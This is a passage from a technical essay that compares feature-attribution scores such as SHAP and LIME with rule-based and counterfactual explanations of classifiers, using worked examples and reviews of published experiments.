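Every row adds up to 3/8, the rise in expected output from 5/8 to 1. In the first row, x1 gets credit for raising it from 5/8 to 3/4, although a steady income alone doesn't guarantee approval. Scores and rules can name different features mainly because a rule gives no credit for making approval more likely.

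Feature scores and rules do name different features for the refused applicant (1,0,0). The only rule is {2,3}, so her steady income (x1) is irrelevant to the refusal. Yet the same calculation gives x1 a score of +1/12, x2 a score of −7/24 and x3 a score of −5/12. The score for x1 is positive because learning about her income raises the expected output from 5/8 to 3/4 if we know nothing else, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if we know only that she has no guarantor.

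This score seems reasonable, since her income counted in her favour and the classifier refused her despite this. She might well want to know that, but no rule for the refusal could show it, because a rule contains only what is needed to guarantee the refusal.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé and colleagues give an example that is much harder to defend. Their model has two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, and returns a number. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, the output is −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. The case to explain is (1,1), which gets the output 1.

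Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this output, but fixing x2 at 1 doesn't, because (0,1) gives 3/2. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1}. Changing x1 changes the output, but changing x2 alone doesn't, so the only contrastive explanation is also {1}.

The four inputs have an average output of 3/4. The expected output is 1 if we know only x1, 5/4 if we know only x2, and 1 if we know both. There are just two orders to consider:

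- If we learn x1 first, it adds 1/4, and x2 then adds nothing.
- If we learn x2 first, it adds 1/2, and x1 then takes away 1/4.

Averaging gives x1 a SHAP score of 0 and x2 a score of 1/4, although x1 is the only feature that matters for fixing or changing this output and x2 is irrelevant to it. x1 scores 0 because +1/4 and −1/4 cancel out. The score of x2 comes entirely from inputs with x1 = 0, where x2 does affect the output.

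Those inputs can make the score of x2 arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a general version of the example, in which the two outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. For any nonzero α, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores α. If α is 100, the two outputs become −599 and 201, and x2 scores 100 even though the output being explained is 1. The model still returns 1 whenever x1 = 1.

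One might suspect that this happens only because the outputs jump about so wildly. But Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with real-valued features in which it happens, including one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. (With such outputs, a rule guarantees that the output stays within a chosen tolerance, since exact equality would be too much to ask.)

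In the two-feature model, either of two small changes to the question makes SHAP and the rule pick out the same feature, x1. We could use SHAP to explain whether the output is 1, instead of how large it is, by replacing the output with 1 if it equals 1 and with 0 otherwise. The scores are then 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2. Or we could keep the original output and compare the case with (0,1) instead of with the average, which gives −1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

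Neither change works in general. The lender's classifier already returns only 0 or 1, but SHAP still gives a score to the refused applicant's irrelevant income. The second change works only for some choices of comparison input, since comparing the case with (0,0) gives 1/2 to x1 and 1 to x2. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that in initial experiments on yes-or-no classifiers, comparing with a fixed input caused many more problems than comparing with an average.

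### How often irrelevant features outscore relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva also looked for such scores in models published by others. They calculated exact SHAP scores and all abductive explanations for every possible input to two decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. They counted an input as a problem if some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 inputs to the meningitis tree (about 20%) and 82 of the 486 inputs to the fruit tree (about 17%). For five decision-diagram classifiers they built from public datasets, it happened for between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs they tested.

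So these scores also occur in models that weren't designed to produce them. But the percentages don't measure how often a user would be badly misled, because an input counts towards them even if the highest-ranked features are all relevant and only a minor feature is ranked wrongly.

One of the meningitis cases is a patient older than five. One rule for the prediction combines the patient's age with the absence of vomiting, and the other combines age with living in a rural area. Age has the highest score, 0.357, while vomiting and area score 0.045 each. The absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) scores −0.143, although it is irrelevant.

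The minus sign means that the absence of petechiae counted against the class the tree predicted, just as the refused applicant's steady income counted against refusal. The count ignores signs, so it groups such cases with ones like the two-feature model, where the ranking is much harder to justify. The meningitis tree also has examples of the opposite problem. For another patient, the area where the patient lives appears in one of four rules but has a score of exactly zero.

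### Are the scores misleading?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that nobody should trust Shapley values as explanations if the way they rank features can be proved inadequate. They judge adequacy by relevance. Létoffé and colleagues make this standard explicit by calling scores misleading unless the irrelevant features, and only those, score zero. By that definition, the score of 1/12 for the refused applicant's income is misleading too.

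One defence of the disagreement between scores and rules is that a score measures how far a feature moves the output away from its average, whereas a rule identifies what fixes the output. If so, we shouldn't expect them to pick out the same features.

Huang and Marques-Silva considered this defence in 2023 and rejected it for two main reasons. They find it hard to see how the scores could have any meaning that keeps them from misleading people, given that a crucial feature can score zero while a useless one gets the largest score. They also point out that advocates of Shapley values promised more than the defence now claims. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who proposed such scores for individual classifications in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and that the contributions would reflect every effect a feature has on the output.

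The first reason isn't very strong, because the defence does give a meaning. In the two-feature model, learning x1 changes the expected output by zero on average, and learning x2 changes it by 1/4.

The appeal to the advocates' own promises is a better argument. Shapley's theory guarantees a score of zero for any feature that never changes v(S), whatever else we know. The feature x2 matters when x1 = 0, so it isn't such a feature and the mathematical property holds. Only the translation into ordinary words fails, since most people would take "no influence on the prediction" to be about this prediction. The promise that scores reflect any effect is false even if we accept the defence, because learning x1 changes the expected output in both orders, yet x1 scores zero.

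Huang and Marques-Silva offer adversarial examples as further support. An adversarial example is an altered input, close to the original, that gets a different prediction. They prove that when the set of changed features is minimal, it contains no irrelevant feature. This adds little independent evidence, because these minimal sets are the contrastive explanations, and we already know that contrastive and abductive explanations involve the same features.

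They also argue, correctly, that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. The two-feature model refutes the theory that SHAP scores measure how much each feature matters for fixing or changing a prediction. But it is consistent with the theory that the scores divide up the difference between the prediction and the average, since 0 and 1/4 add up to the rise from 3/4 to 1.

The critics have therefore shown that we can't infer from a feature's score, whether zero or high, whether the feature matters to a prediction, if "matter" relates to guaranteeing or reversing the output. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP, which seems fair for conclusions that depend on such inferences.

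The scores and the rules don't contradict each other, because both can be true of the same model and input. But the defence hasn't shown that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know a feature's average effect on the expected output. I suspect much of the dispute would disappear if everyone stopped calling both "importance".

### Scores built from rules

To measure how much each feature matters for guaranteeing the prediction, we can build the scores from the rules themselves. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) propose the simplest way to do this in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*. They define a feature's formal feature attribution as the share of all abductive explanations that include it.

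In one example, a model trained on census data predicts that someone earns less than $50,000. Only two rules explain the prediction. One consists of the person's education and working hours, and the other of education and marital status. Education is in both rules and scores 1, while hours and marital status are each in one and score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both gave some weight to the person's relationship within the household, which is irrelevant because it is in neither rule.

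For the approved applicant (1,1,1), each feature occurs in one of the two rules, {3} and {1,2}, so all three score 1/2. This seems to undervalue x3, which guarantees approval by itself. Yu and colleagues recognise the problem and define a weighted version, which divides one point equally among the features in each rule and then averages over the rules. This gives 1/2 to x3 and 1/4 each to x1 and x2.

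The other approach, corrected SHAP, keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the expected output with a value of 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In each order of learning the features, all the credit goes to the feature that changes this value from 0 to 1. For (1,1,1), that feature is x3 whenever we learn it first or second, which happens in four of the six orders. In the order x1, x2, x3 it is x2, and in the order x2, x1, x3 it is x1. The scores are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Marques-Silva and colleagues note the similarity to a measure of voting power that Shapley and Shubik published in 1954, which gives voters credit when their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

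Corrected SHAP meets the critics' standard. If a feature belongs to some rule, the rest of that rule isn't sufficient without it, so in at least one order, adding the feature makes the set sufficient and it scores above zero. If a feature belongs to no rule, any sufficient set that includes it also contains a rule without it, so the set was already sufficient before the feature was added, and the feature scores zero.

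Corrected SHAP also works when the classes have no natural numeric values. If a model sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses, its outputs have no sensible average, but we can still check whether a set of features guarantees "dog".

The next table gives the scores of x1, x2 and x3, in that order, for the lender's two applicants.

| Method | (1,1,1), approved | (1,0,0), refused |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1/12, 1/12, 5/24 | 1/12, −7/24, −5/12 |
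| Formal feature attribution | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Weighted version | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Corrected SHAP | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

The rules don't determine a single ranking, so anyone who wants a "correct" score still has to decide how to count. Formal feature attribution and corrected SHAP use the same rules, but the first scores all three features equally, at (1,1,1), while the second gives x3 four times the score of x1.

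The scores built from rules also lose some information. They are never negative, so they can't show that the refused applicant's income counted in her favour. Corrected SHAP is all-or-nothing. If 999 of every 1,000 inputs that share a set of feature values were approved, that set would still be worth 0, the same as knowing none of the values.

At (1,1,1), corrected SHAP, the critics' remedy, gives the same scores as ordinary SHAP does when it compares the applicant with (0,0,0). In the lender's classifier, changing a feature from 1 to 0 can never help an applicant, so the worst case is that all the unknown features are 0. If the known features secure approval even then, they guarantee it. A single comparison may not reproduce corrected SHAP's scores for classifiers in which a feature sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, because the worst case can then depend on which features we already know.

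Both kinds of score take a lot of computation to calculate exactly. Formal feature attribution needs the complete list of rules, which can be very long. Yu and colleagues approximate it with a search that they can stop at any time. They search for contrastive explanations and collect the abductive ones found along the way, because in their experience this produces many rules early on. A program called nuSHAP estimates corrected SHAP from a random sample of feature orders. To save time, it usually tests only a sample of inputs when checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction.

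### Testing LIME and SHAP against the rules

We can test a rule by looking for exceptions, as Geng and colleagues did with Anchors. A list of feature scores can't have exceptions, so researchers have instead compared the rankings from LIME and SHAP with rankings derived from rules.

Yu and colleagues did this for models built from many small decision trees, on 11 datasets with between about 7 and 15 features. For every case in the test data, they ranked the features separately by exact formal feature attribution, absolute LIME score and absolute SHAP score. One of their two measures of agreement between rankings was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The dataset averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. By this measure, neither ranking is a good indicator of how often a feature occurs in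 the rules.

SHAP did better on images of 10 by 10 pixels, with averages between 0.24 and 0.48, while LIME stayed below zero. On images of 28 by 28 pixels, both again did worse than the approximate rule-based scores. But exact scores weren't feasible to compute for these images, so the researchers used their own approximation from a two-hour run as the standard. That favors the approximate rule-based scores, which came from shorter runs of the same program.

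One case suggests why the rankings differ. For a defendant whom the model expected to reoffend, formal feature attribution and LIME both ranked not being Asian as the most important feature, while SHAP gave it very little weight. A rule has to hold for every combination of values, however rare. If the model treats Asian defendants differently, a rule may therefore have to exclude them even if the data contain hardly any. SHAP averages over people like those in the data, so a rare value has little effect on its scores. The better choice depends on whether we care about all possible defendants or typical ones.

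Yu and colleagues call the LIME and SHAP attributions "quite erroneous". Their data show only that these attributions are poor estimates of formal feature attribution. Exact scores of the two kinds can differ without either being wrong, as they do for (1,1,1). The researchers' conclusion is more careful, since it is conditional on agreeing that formal feature attribution is the correct measure.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP on five kinds of model and 11 datasets. They drew 50 cases at random from each dataset, or 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had sampled, so that neither had more information about the model. They compared the top five features in the two rankings by rank-biased overlap. This measure takes the share of features the rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on, and gives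 each share half the weight of the one before.

They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores. The next table compares their mean overlaps, using SHAP's signed scores, with the overlap expected from two random rankings. The last column, which is not theirs, follows from the usual formula for the measure, in which the top d features of two random rankings of n features share d/n of their members on average.

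| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
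| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Essentially no correlation" fairly describes the result for MNIST, and perhaps for coil2000. It is wrong for the other nine datasets, where the overlap is well above chance. The agreement is often weak and varies a lot from case to case. On connect-4, the overlap ranged from 0 to 0.90. On iris, however, the rankings overlap by 0.84, so they are closely related.

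The researchers are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1, but it can't with the usual formula. The five weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to 0.97, so even identical rankings score only 0.97. On iris, which has four features, the maximum is 0.94. The highest reported overlaps are 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two programs probably agreed perfectly in some cases.

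The results for corral and mux6 are the most informative. Both datasets have six yes-or-no features, so each has only 64 possible inputs, and SHAP sampled nearly all of them. The rules that nuSHAP used there were therefore close to true guarantees. SHAP also ran in its exact mode on these datasets, so sampling error can explain little of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement is substantial, though far from total, and comes mostly from the difference between the two definitions of a score.

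For MNIST, by contrast, nuSHAP checked its rules on only about 2,900 images with 784 pixels each. A few pixels can easily look sufficient for a prediction if no image in such a small sample contradicts them, so an overlap of zero between rules and scores may reflect bad rules as much as bad scores.

Marques-Silva and colleagues nevertheless say that SHAP was "misleading in almost all of the tests considered". They count every departure from nuSHAP as an error in SHAP, which assumes that SHAP should measure what guarantees the prediction. The experiment can't establish that assumption, but it does show that a user who wants to know which features guarantee a prediction shouldn't rely on SHAP's ranking, especially when the model has dozens of features or more.

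## Feature scores and counterfactuals: sufficient and necessary features

SHAP's ranking is a poor guide to which features guarantee a prediction, but it might still help someone who wants to know which features to change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2020) proposes a simple account of how scores and counterfactuals fit together. On this account, counterfactual methods pick out features that were necessary for the output, LIME and SHAP pick out features that are sufficient for it, and a good explanation needs both.

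The idea is attractive because it would mean that many explanations that seem to conflict describe different aspects of the prediction. Whether it is right depends on what "sufficient" and "necessary" mean and what the methods compute.

### Actual causes and but-for causes

Studies of cause and effect usually estimate what something does, such as how much a drug helps. The theory of actual causality, which Mothilal and Tan take from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, starts from an event that has already happened and looks for what caused it. Here the event is the model's output and the possible causes are the feature values. A set of feature values is an actual cause of the output if it meets three conditions:

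1. The values and the output really occurred.
2. We can set the other features in some way (or leave them alone) so that the output stays the same while the set keeps its values, but changes if the set takes some other values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause meets the second condition with the other features left alone. But for these values, the output would have been different.

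None of the three features is a but-for cause of the approval of (1,1,1), because changing only one feature never leads to a refusal. All three are still actual causes, because the approval depends on x1 and on x2 if we set x3 to 0, and on x3 if we set x1 to 0.

On a strict reading of the third condition, the pair {1,3} is not a but-for cause, since each of its members is already an actual cause. But Mothilal and Tan say that the features changed in a smallest counterfactual are a but-for cause, so they seem to compare the pair only with smaller sets of changes that change the prediction while the other features keep their values. On that reading, the but-for causes are the contrastive explanations, {1,3} and {2,3}.

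Every relevant feature is an actual cause, but an actual cause can be irrelevant. If we drop a relevant feature from a rule that contains it, some input meets the remaining conditions but gets a different output. Giving the feature its original value in that input brings back the original output. To see that an actual cause can be irrelevant, suppose a classifier approves everyone with x1 = 1 and, among the rest, only (0,0,1). The only rule for (1,1,1) is then {1}, so x3 is irrelevant. However, x3 = 1 is an actual cause of the approval, because the decision depends on it once we set x1 and x2 to 0.

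### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

One suitable setting of the other features, however far-fetched, is enough to make something an actual cause. Mothilal and Tan therefore measure how often a feature is a cause, and how often it is enough:

α = Pr(xj is a cause of y* | xj = a, y = y*)

β = Pr(y = y* | xj ← a)

Here a is the feature's value, y* is the output, and the arrow means setting the feature to that value. The first measure is necessity and the second is sufficiency, both averaged over a chosen set of inputs called contexts. For counterfactuals, only but-for causes count, so necessity becomes how often changing the feature alone changes the output.

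We can use the lender's eight possible inputs as contexts. Of the three approved applicants with a steady income, only (1,1,0) would be refused without it, so the necessity of a steady income is 1/3. Of the four approved applicants with a guarantor, three would be refused without one, so the necessity of a guarantor is 3/4. The sufficiency of a steady income is 3/4 and that of a guarantor is 1. The guarantor ranks first on both measures.

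If we instead consider only the applicant (1,1,1) and change her features one at a time, every feature has a necessity of zero. The choice of contexts can therefore matter as much as the choice between the two measures.

### Do the methods measure what the account says?

In Mothilal and Tan's two-feature example, the model returns 1 if 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5. The input being explained is (1,1), and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The first two rows of the table follow from the formula, and the others are scores that Mothilal and Tan report. The scores in the last two rows are based on how often each feature changes in the counterfactuals. One of these rows uses DiCE, which looks for a varied set of counterfactuals, and the other uses Mothilal and Tan's own version of the method from Wachter and colleagues.

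| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (chance that redrawing only this feature changes the output) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency (chance that redrawing only the other feature keeps the output) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, compared with the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, compared with the median input | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Score from DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Score from the Wachter method | 1.0 | 0.975 |

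The scores from counterfactuals are a poor measure of necessity. x1 is nearly twice as necessary as x2, but both programs score the features almost equally. The score counts every change to a feature equally, even if the change was small or unnecessary. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva found that DiCE sometimes recommends unnecessary changes.

SHAP combines necessity and sufficiency. If we learn a feature first, it adds its sufficiency minus the average output (about 0.03 here). If we learn it last, it adds its necessity, the chance that redrawing it alone would have changed the output. With two features these are the only positions, so x1 gets (0.50 − 0.03 + 0.89)/2 = 0.68 and x2 gets (0.11 − 0.03 + 0.50)/2 = 0.29. These are almost exactly the reported scores. With more features, most positions lie between first and last, and the score also includes the gains there.

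*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) states that, for a yes-or-no output, the worth SHAP gives to a set of features is the set's probability of sufficiency. A feature's score is therefore the average amount by which adding it increases the sufficiency of the features already known.

The account is exactly right in one special case, when a single feature guarantees approval. Learning that feature always raises the expected output to 1, and no other feature can raise it further. Its SHAP score must therefore be higher than that of every feature that doesn't guarantee approval by itself, as the guarantor's is at (1,1,1). The decisive feature in the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues could score zero only because that model returned numbers instead of yes or no.

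LIME is also a mixture. Mothilal and Tan describe it as estimating the sufficiency of the feature's actual value minus that of an alternative value. For the lender's classifier, with all eight inputs weighted equally, this gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 for x3 and 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 for x1. But 3/4 and 1/4 are also the shares of cases in which switching the feature changes the decision, so we could just as well say that LIME measures necessity here. (The real LIME gives more weight to inputs close to the case, so its scores would differ.)

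### The experiment on income and credit data

Mothilal and Tan also tested whether highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient in practice. They used three public datasets: Adult-Income (whether someone earns more than $50,000; 8 features), LendingClub (whether borrowers repay; 8 features) and German-Credit (credit risk; 20 features). They ranked the features for 200 test cases from each dataset with LIME and SHAP. They then searched for counterfactuals with DiCE, which three of the paper's four authors had built, and with their version of the Wachter method.

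To measure necessity, they let only one feature change, the first, second or third in a ranking, and recorded the share of the requested counterfactuals that the program found. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let all the others change, and recorded how much this share fell compared with a search in which every feature could change. They requested between one and eight counterfactuals at a time.

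In German-Credit, each of the top three features had a necessity below 50%, and often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three flipped the prediction almost every time. The pattern was the same but weaker in Adult-Income.

LendingClub was different because one of its features is a grade the company assigns to indicate how likely a borrower is to repay. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to change the prediction when the program had to find only one counterfactual.

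Sufficiency was near 0 in Adult-Income and German-Credit. With DiCE, it stayed below 20% even for the top feature in LendingClub.

The rankings contained some information, since higher-ranked features usually had higher necessity. The only exception was LIME's second feature in Adult-Income, which was education for most people. But Mothilal and Tan emphasise that top features are "often neither necessary nor sufficient", which is true by their measures, though the design made it hard to get any other result.

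The necessity test compares one feature with all those outside the top three, which number 17 in German-Credit. A search that can change 17 features has far more options than a search that can change only one, regardless of the features' importance. A fairer test would compare the top feature with one lower down, or the top three with three others. Mothilal and Tan also let the top three change together, which raised necessity, but not to 100% when the program had to find more than one counterfactual.

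Asking for many different counterfactuals also limits the necessity of features with few possible values. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so when the program must find eight counterfactuals, its necessity can't exceed 1/8. The LendingClub grade has seven levels, so it has six alternatives and its necessity can't exceed 6/8. This could partly explain why the grade's necessity fell as more counterfactuals were requested.

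Sufficiency has a similar problem, because a single feature out of 20 will rarely guarantee a prediction. Exact rules usually need many more features than one, so we can learn little about LIME or SHAP from a near-zero result for single features. Fixing the top three features together gave similarly low sufficiency, but most exact rules need more than three.

The test also measures something stricter than β. Suppose we hold x1 fixed for the applicant (1,1,1) and ask for one counterfactual. The search finds (1,0,0), so the measured sufficiency is 0, although β is 3/4. The test could also overstate sufficiency, as it did in LendingClub, where the Wachter method often failed to find several different counterfactuals.

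SHAP used the median input as its baseline. In the two-feature example, this choice gives x2 a score of zero, although lowering x2 to 0.49 is enough to change the output. According to the paper's supplement, the choice may have limited SHAP's performance.

### When counterfactuals produce a ranking

Mothilal and Tan also averaged the scores from counterfactuals over the 200 cases and compared them with the average LIME and SHAP scores. In German-Credit, the correlation (1 is a perfect linear relationship, 0 is none) between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. In 98% of cases, DiCE's top two features were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th.

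The difference between necessity and sufficiency can't be the whole explanation. Scores from the Wachter method should measure necessity too, but they agreed more closely with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE. This is probably because DiCE generates varied counterfactuals, so it changes features that the closest counterfactual would leave unchanged.

The same problem appears in their case study of a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 222 features, of which 13 are recorded at triage (the first assessment of how urgent a case is), 9 are demographic, such as race and gender, and 200 are yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. Across 200 patients, DiCE ranked the triage features as most important, LIME the complaints, and SHAP the demographic features.

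DiCE's counterfactuals showed that changing demographic features can change the model's prediction. An auditor who saw only LIME's ranking might conclude that the model hardly uses race or gender. That conclusion may be false even if LIME's scores are accurate, because a feature with a low average rank can still matter for some predictions.

We should be careful with these rankings. SHAP gave many of the complaints scores close to zero, and the researchers assigned tied features the worst rank available. They chose this rule to make the methods easier to tell apart, and only SHAP's ranking depends on it. DiCE also had difficulty with so many features. When set to produce eight counterfactuals, it found eight different valid ones for only 53 of the 200 patients.

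LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated in the hospital case, though both should measure sufficiency on the proposed account. LIME's ranking was also a poor guide to necessity. Changing the feature it ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of the patient's condition.

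The experiment shows that explanation programs from around 2020 could give very different rankings for the same model. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from what the methods measure and how much came from their settings or failed searches.

### Other definitions of the same two words

Other researchers use "necessary" and "sufficient" for different quantities. Watson and colleagues define the sufficiency of a condition as the share of inputs meeting it that get the outcome, and its necessity as the share of inputs with the outcome that meet it. Sufficiency is then like a search engine's precision (the share of its results that are relevant), and necessity is like its recall (the share of relevant pages that it finds).

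*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) describes a system called LEWIS, which defines necessity and sufficiency by intervention. A feature value is necessary to the extent that approved applicants who have it would be refused without it. It is sufficient to the extent that refused applicants who lack it would be approved with it. A third score, which combines the two, is the probability that an applicant would be approved with the value and refused without it.

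The next table applies these definitions to the lender's classifier, with a fourth yes-or-no feature, x4, that the classifier ignores. The calculations assume all inputs are equally likely. The last row is a measure from 2026.

| Measure | x1 (income) | x3 (guarantor) | x4 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothilal and Tan, necessity | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Mothilal and Tan, sufficiency | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
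| Watson and colleagues, necessity | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Watson and colleagues, sufficiency | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
| LEWIS, necessity | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| LEWIS, sufficiency | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| LEWIS, combined | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Regional measure (2026) | 3/8 | 3/4 | 15/64 |

All of these measures rank the guarantor above income, but they score the ignored feature very differently. LEWIS always gives it 0, whereas the other two definitions give it a sufficiency of 5/8 because the classifier approves 5/8 of all inputs. A sufficiency score therefore means little until we compare it with this overall approval rate.

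By Watson and colleagues' definition, the necessity of x4 is 1/2, since half of the approved inputs happen to have it. Necessity would be a bad measure of influence, but it is useful for seeing how much of the outcome a set of rules covers. The rule {3} covers 4/5 of approvals, and {3} and {1,2} together cover all of them.

Watson and colleagues use their measures in a method called LENS, which goes through sets of conditions in a chosen order of preference, such as fewest conditions first. It keeps each set whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, unless it has already kept a preferable one, and then reports how much of the outcome the kept sets cover together. If we check every possible input and set the threshold to 1, the kept sets that contain only an applicant's own feature values are her abductive explanations.

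LENS also describes a counterfactual as a smallest change that is sufficient for the opposite outcome. If changing a set of features is sufficient for refusal, that set was necessary for approval in the but-for sense. So whether we say a counterfactual explains necessity or sufficiency is partly a choice of words.

In tests on German credit data, the feature sets LENS found had higher sufficiency than SHAP's top one to nine features. This is expected, because LENS picked the most sufficient set of each size, while SHAP doesn't select for sufficiency. Anchors does, so the comparison with it is more informative. Both methods were used to find rules with a sufficiency of at least 0.9 for 100 cases. Anchors missed this threshold in 14% of the cases, while LENS always reached it. But LENS has to check every subset of features, so it can't handle raw images or long texts. For emails, the researchers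 first reduced each message to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

LEWIS has different requirements for sufficient and necessary features. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, the algorithm refused Maeve's loan application. The purpose of her loan has a sufficiency score of 28%, which means she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose had been furniture. For Irrfan, whose application was approved, credit history has a necessity score of 53%, which is the chance that a worse history would have led to refusal.

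Calculating such scores requires a diagram of which features affect which others. Even with one, past data generally give only a range for each score. They give an exact score if the diagram shows which other factors to adjust for and if a better value of the feature can never turn an approval into a refusal. The lender's classifier meets the second condition, but a model that penalises both very low and very high amounts of existing credit would not.

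In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) revise the measures instead of repeating the 2021 experiment. They look for a region of inputs A and a region of outputs B such that inputs in A usually lead to outputs in B and inputs outside A usually don't. Their measure is the product of these two probabilities. For A = "has a guarantor" and B = "approved", the measure is 1 × 3/4 = 3/4.

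Searching over regions deals with one weakness of the earlier experiment, because a region can involve several features at once. But the new measure compares different applicants inside and outside the region instead of changing one feature of the same applicant, so it gives 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/64 to a feature that the classifier ignores. A low positive value therefore isn't evidence that the region matters.

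### Scores that cannot show what a change would do

The 2021 experiment tested whether scores happen to be informative about changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many kinds of scores can't be relied on for this. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over some comparison inputs.
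- It is linear: if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have by itself.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a comparison input to the actual one.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a lender rates applicants by income alone, and one applicant gets 0.6 when the average is 0.5. By completeness, the score for income must be 0.1. But she can't infer from this score whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her rating. Ratings could rise or fall with income near hers, and the ratings of people with very different incomes could still bring the average to 0.5. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

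In the theorem, a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes when a feature changes by up to some amount. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true (specificity) and rejects it when the second is true (sensitivity), each for the worst possible model. The two numbers can't add up to more than 1. Flipping a coin gives 1/2 for each, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

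The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the case and some comparison inputs lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks normally are. The theorem doesn't apply to the lender's classifier because its features have only two values.

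The worst possible model may look nothing like the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues offer two further results. In a family of very simple curves with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether small changes to it would matter. The experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee.

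In one study of clinical trials, researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general, though the conclusion may still have been true.

The simplest way around the theorem is to query the model. To find out whether a higher income would help, we can raise the income in the input and look at the output. The theorem doesn't limit counterfactuals, because each one includes the result of such a query. The gradient (the model's slope at the input) is also reliable for small enough changes. Most methods work for linear models, which have the same slope everywhere.

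LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, are local methods and fall outside the theorem, but they are not necessarily accurate. Although they could beat SHAP on simple tabular data, every method was close to guessing on images.

### Useful advice that jumps

Counterfactuals also have a limitation, which follows from *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022). The paper studies explanations that give recourse, meaning they tell people how to get a better result. It treats an explanation as an arrow from the person's input in the direction of a change. The explanation gives recourse if following the arrow leads to a good enough result whenever one is within reach. It is robust if a tiny change in the input never changes the arrow abruptly. A counterfactual is also an explanation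 of this kind, with an arrow from the original input to the altered one.

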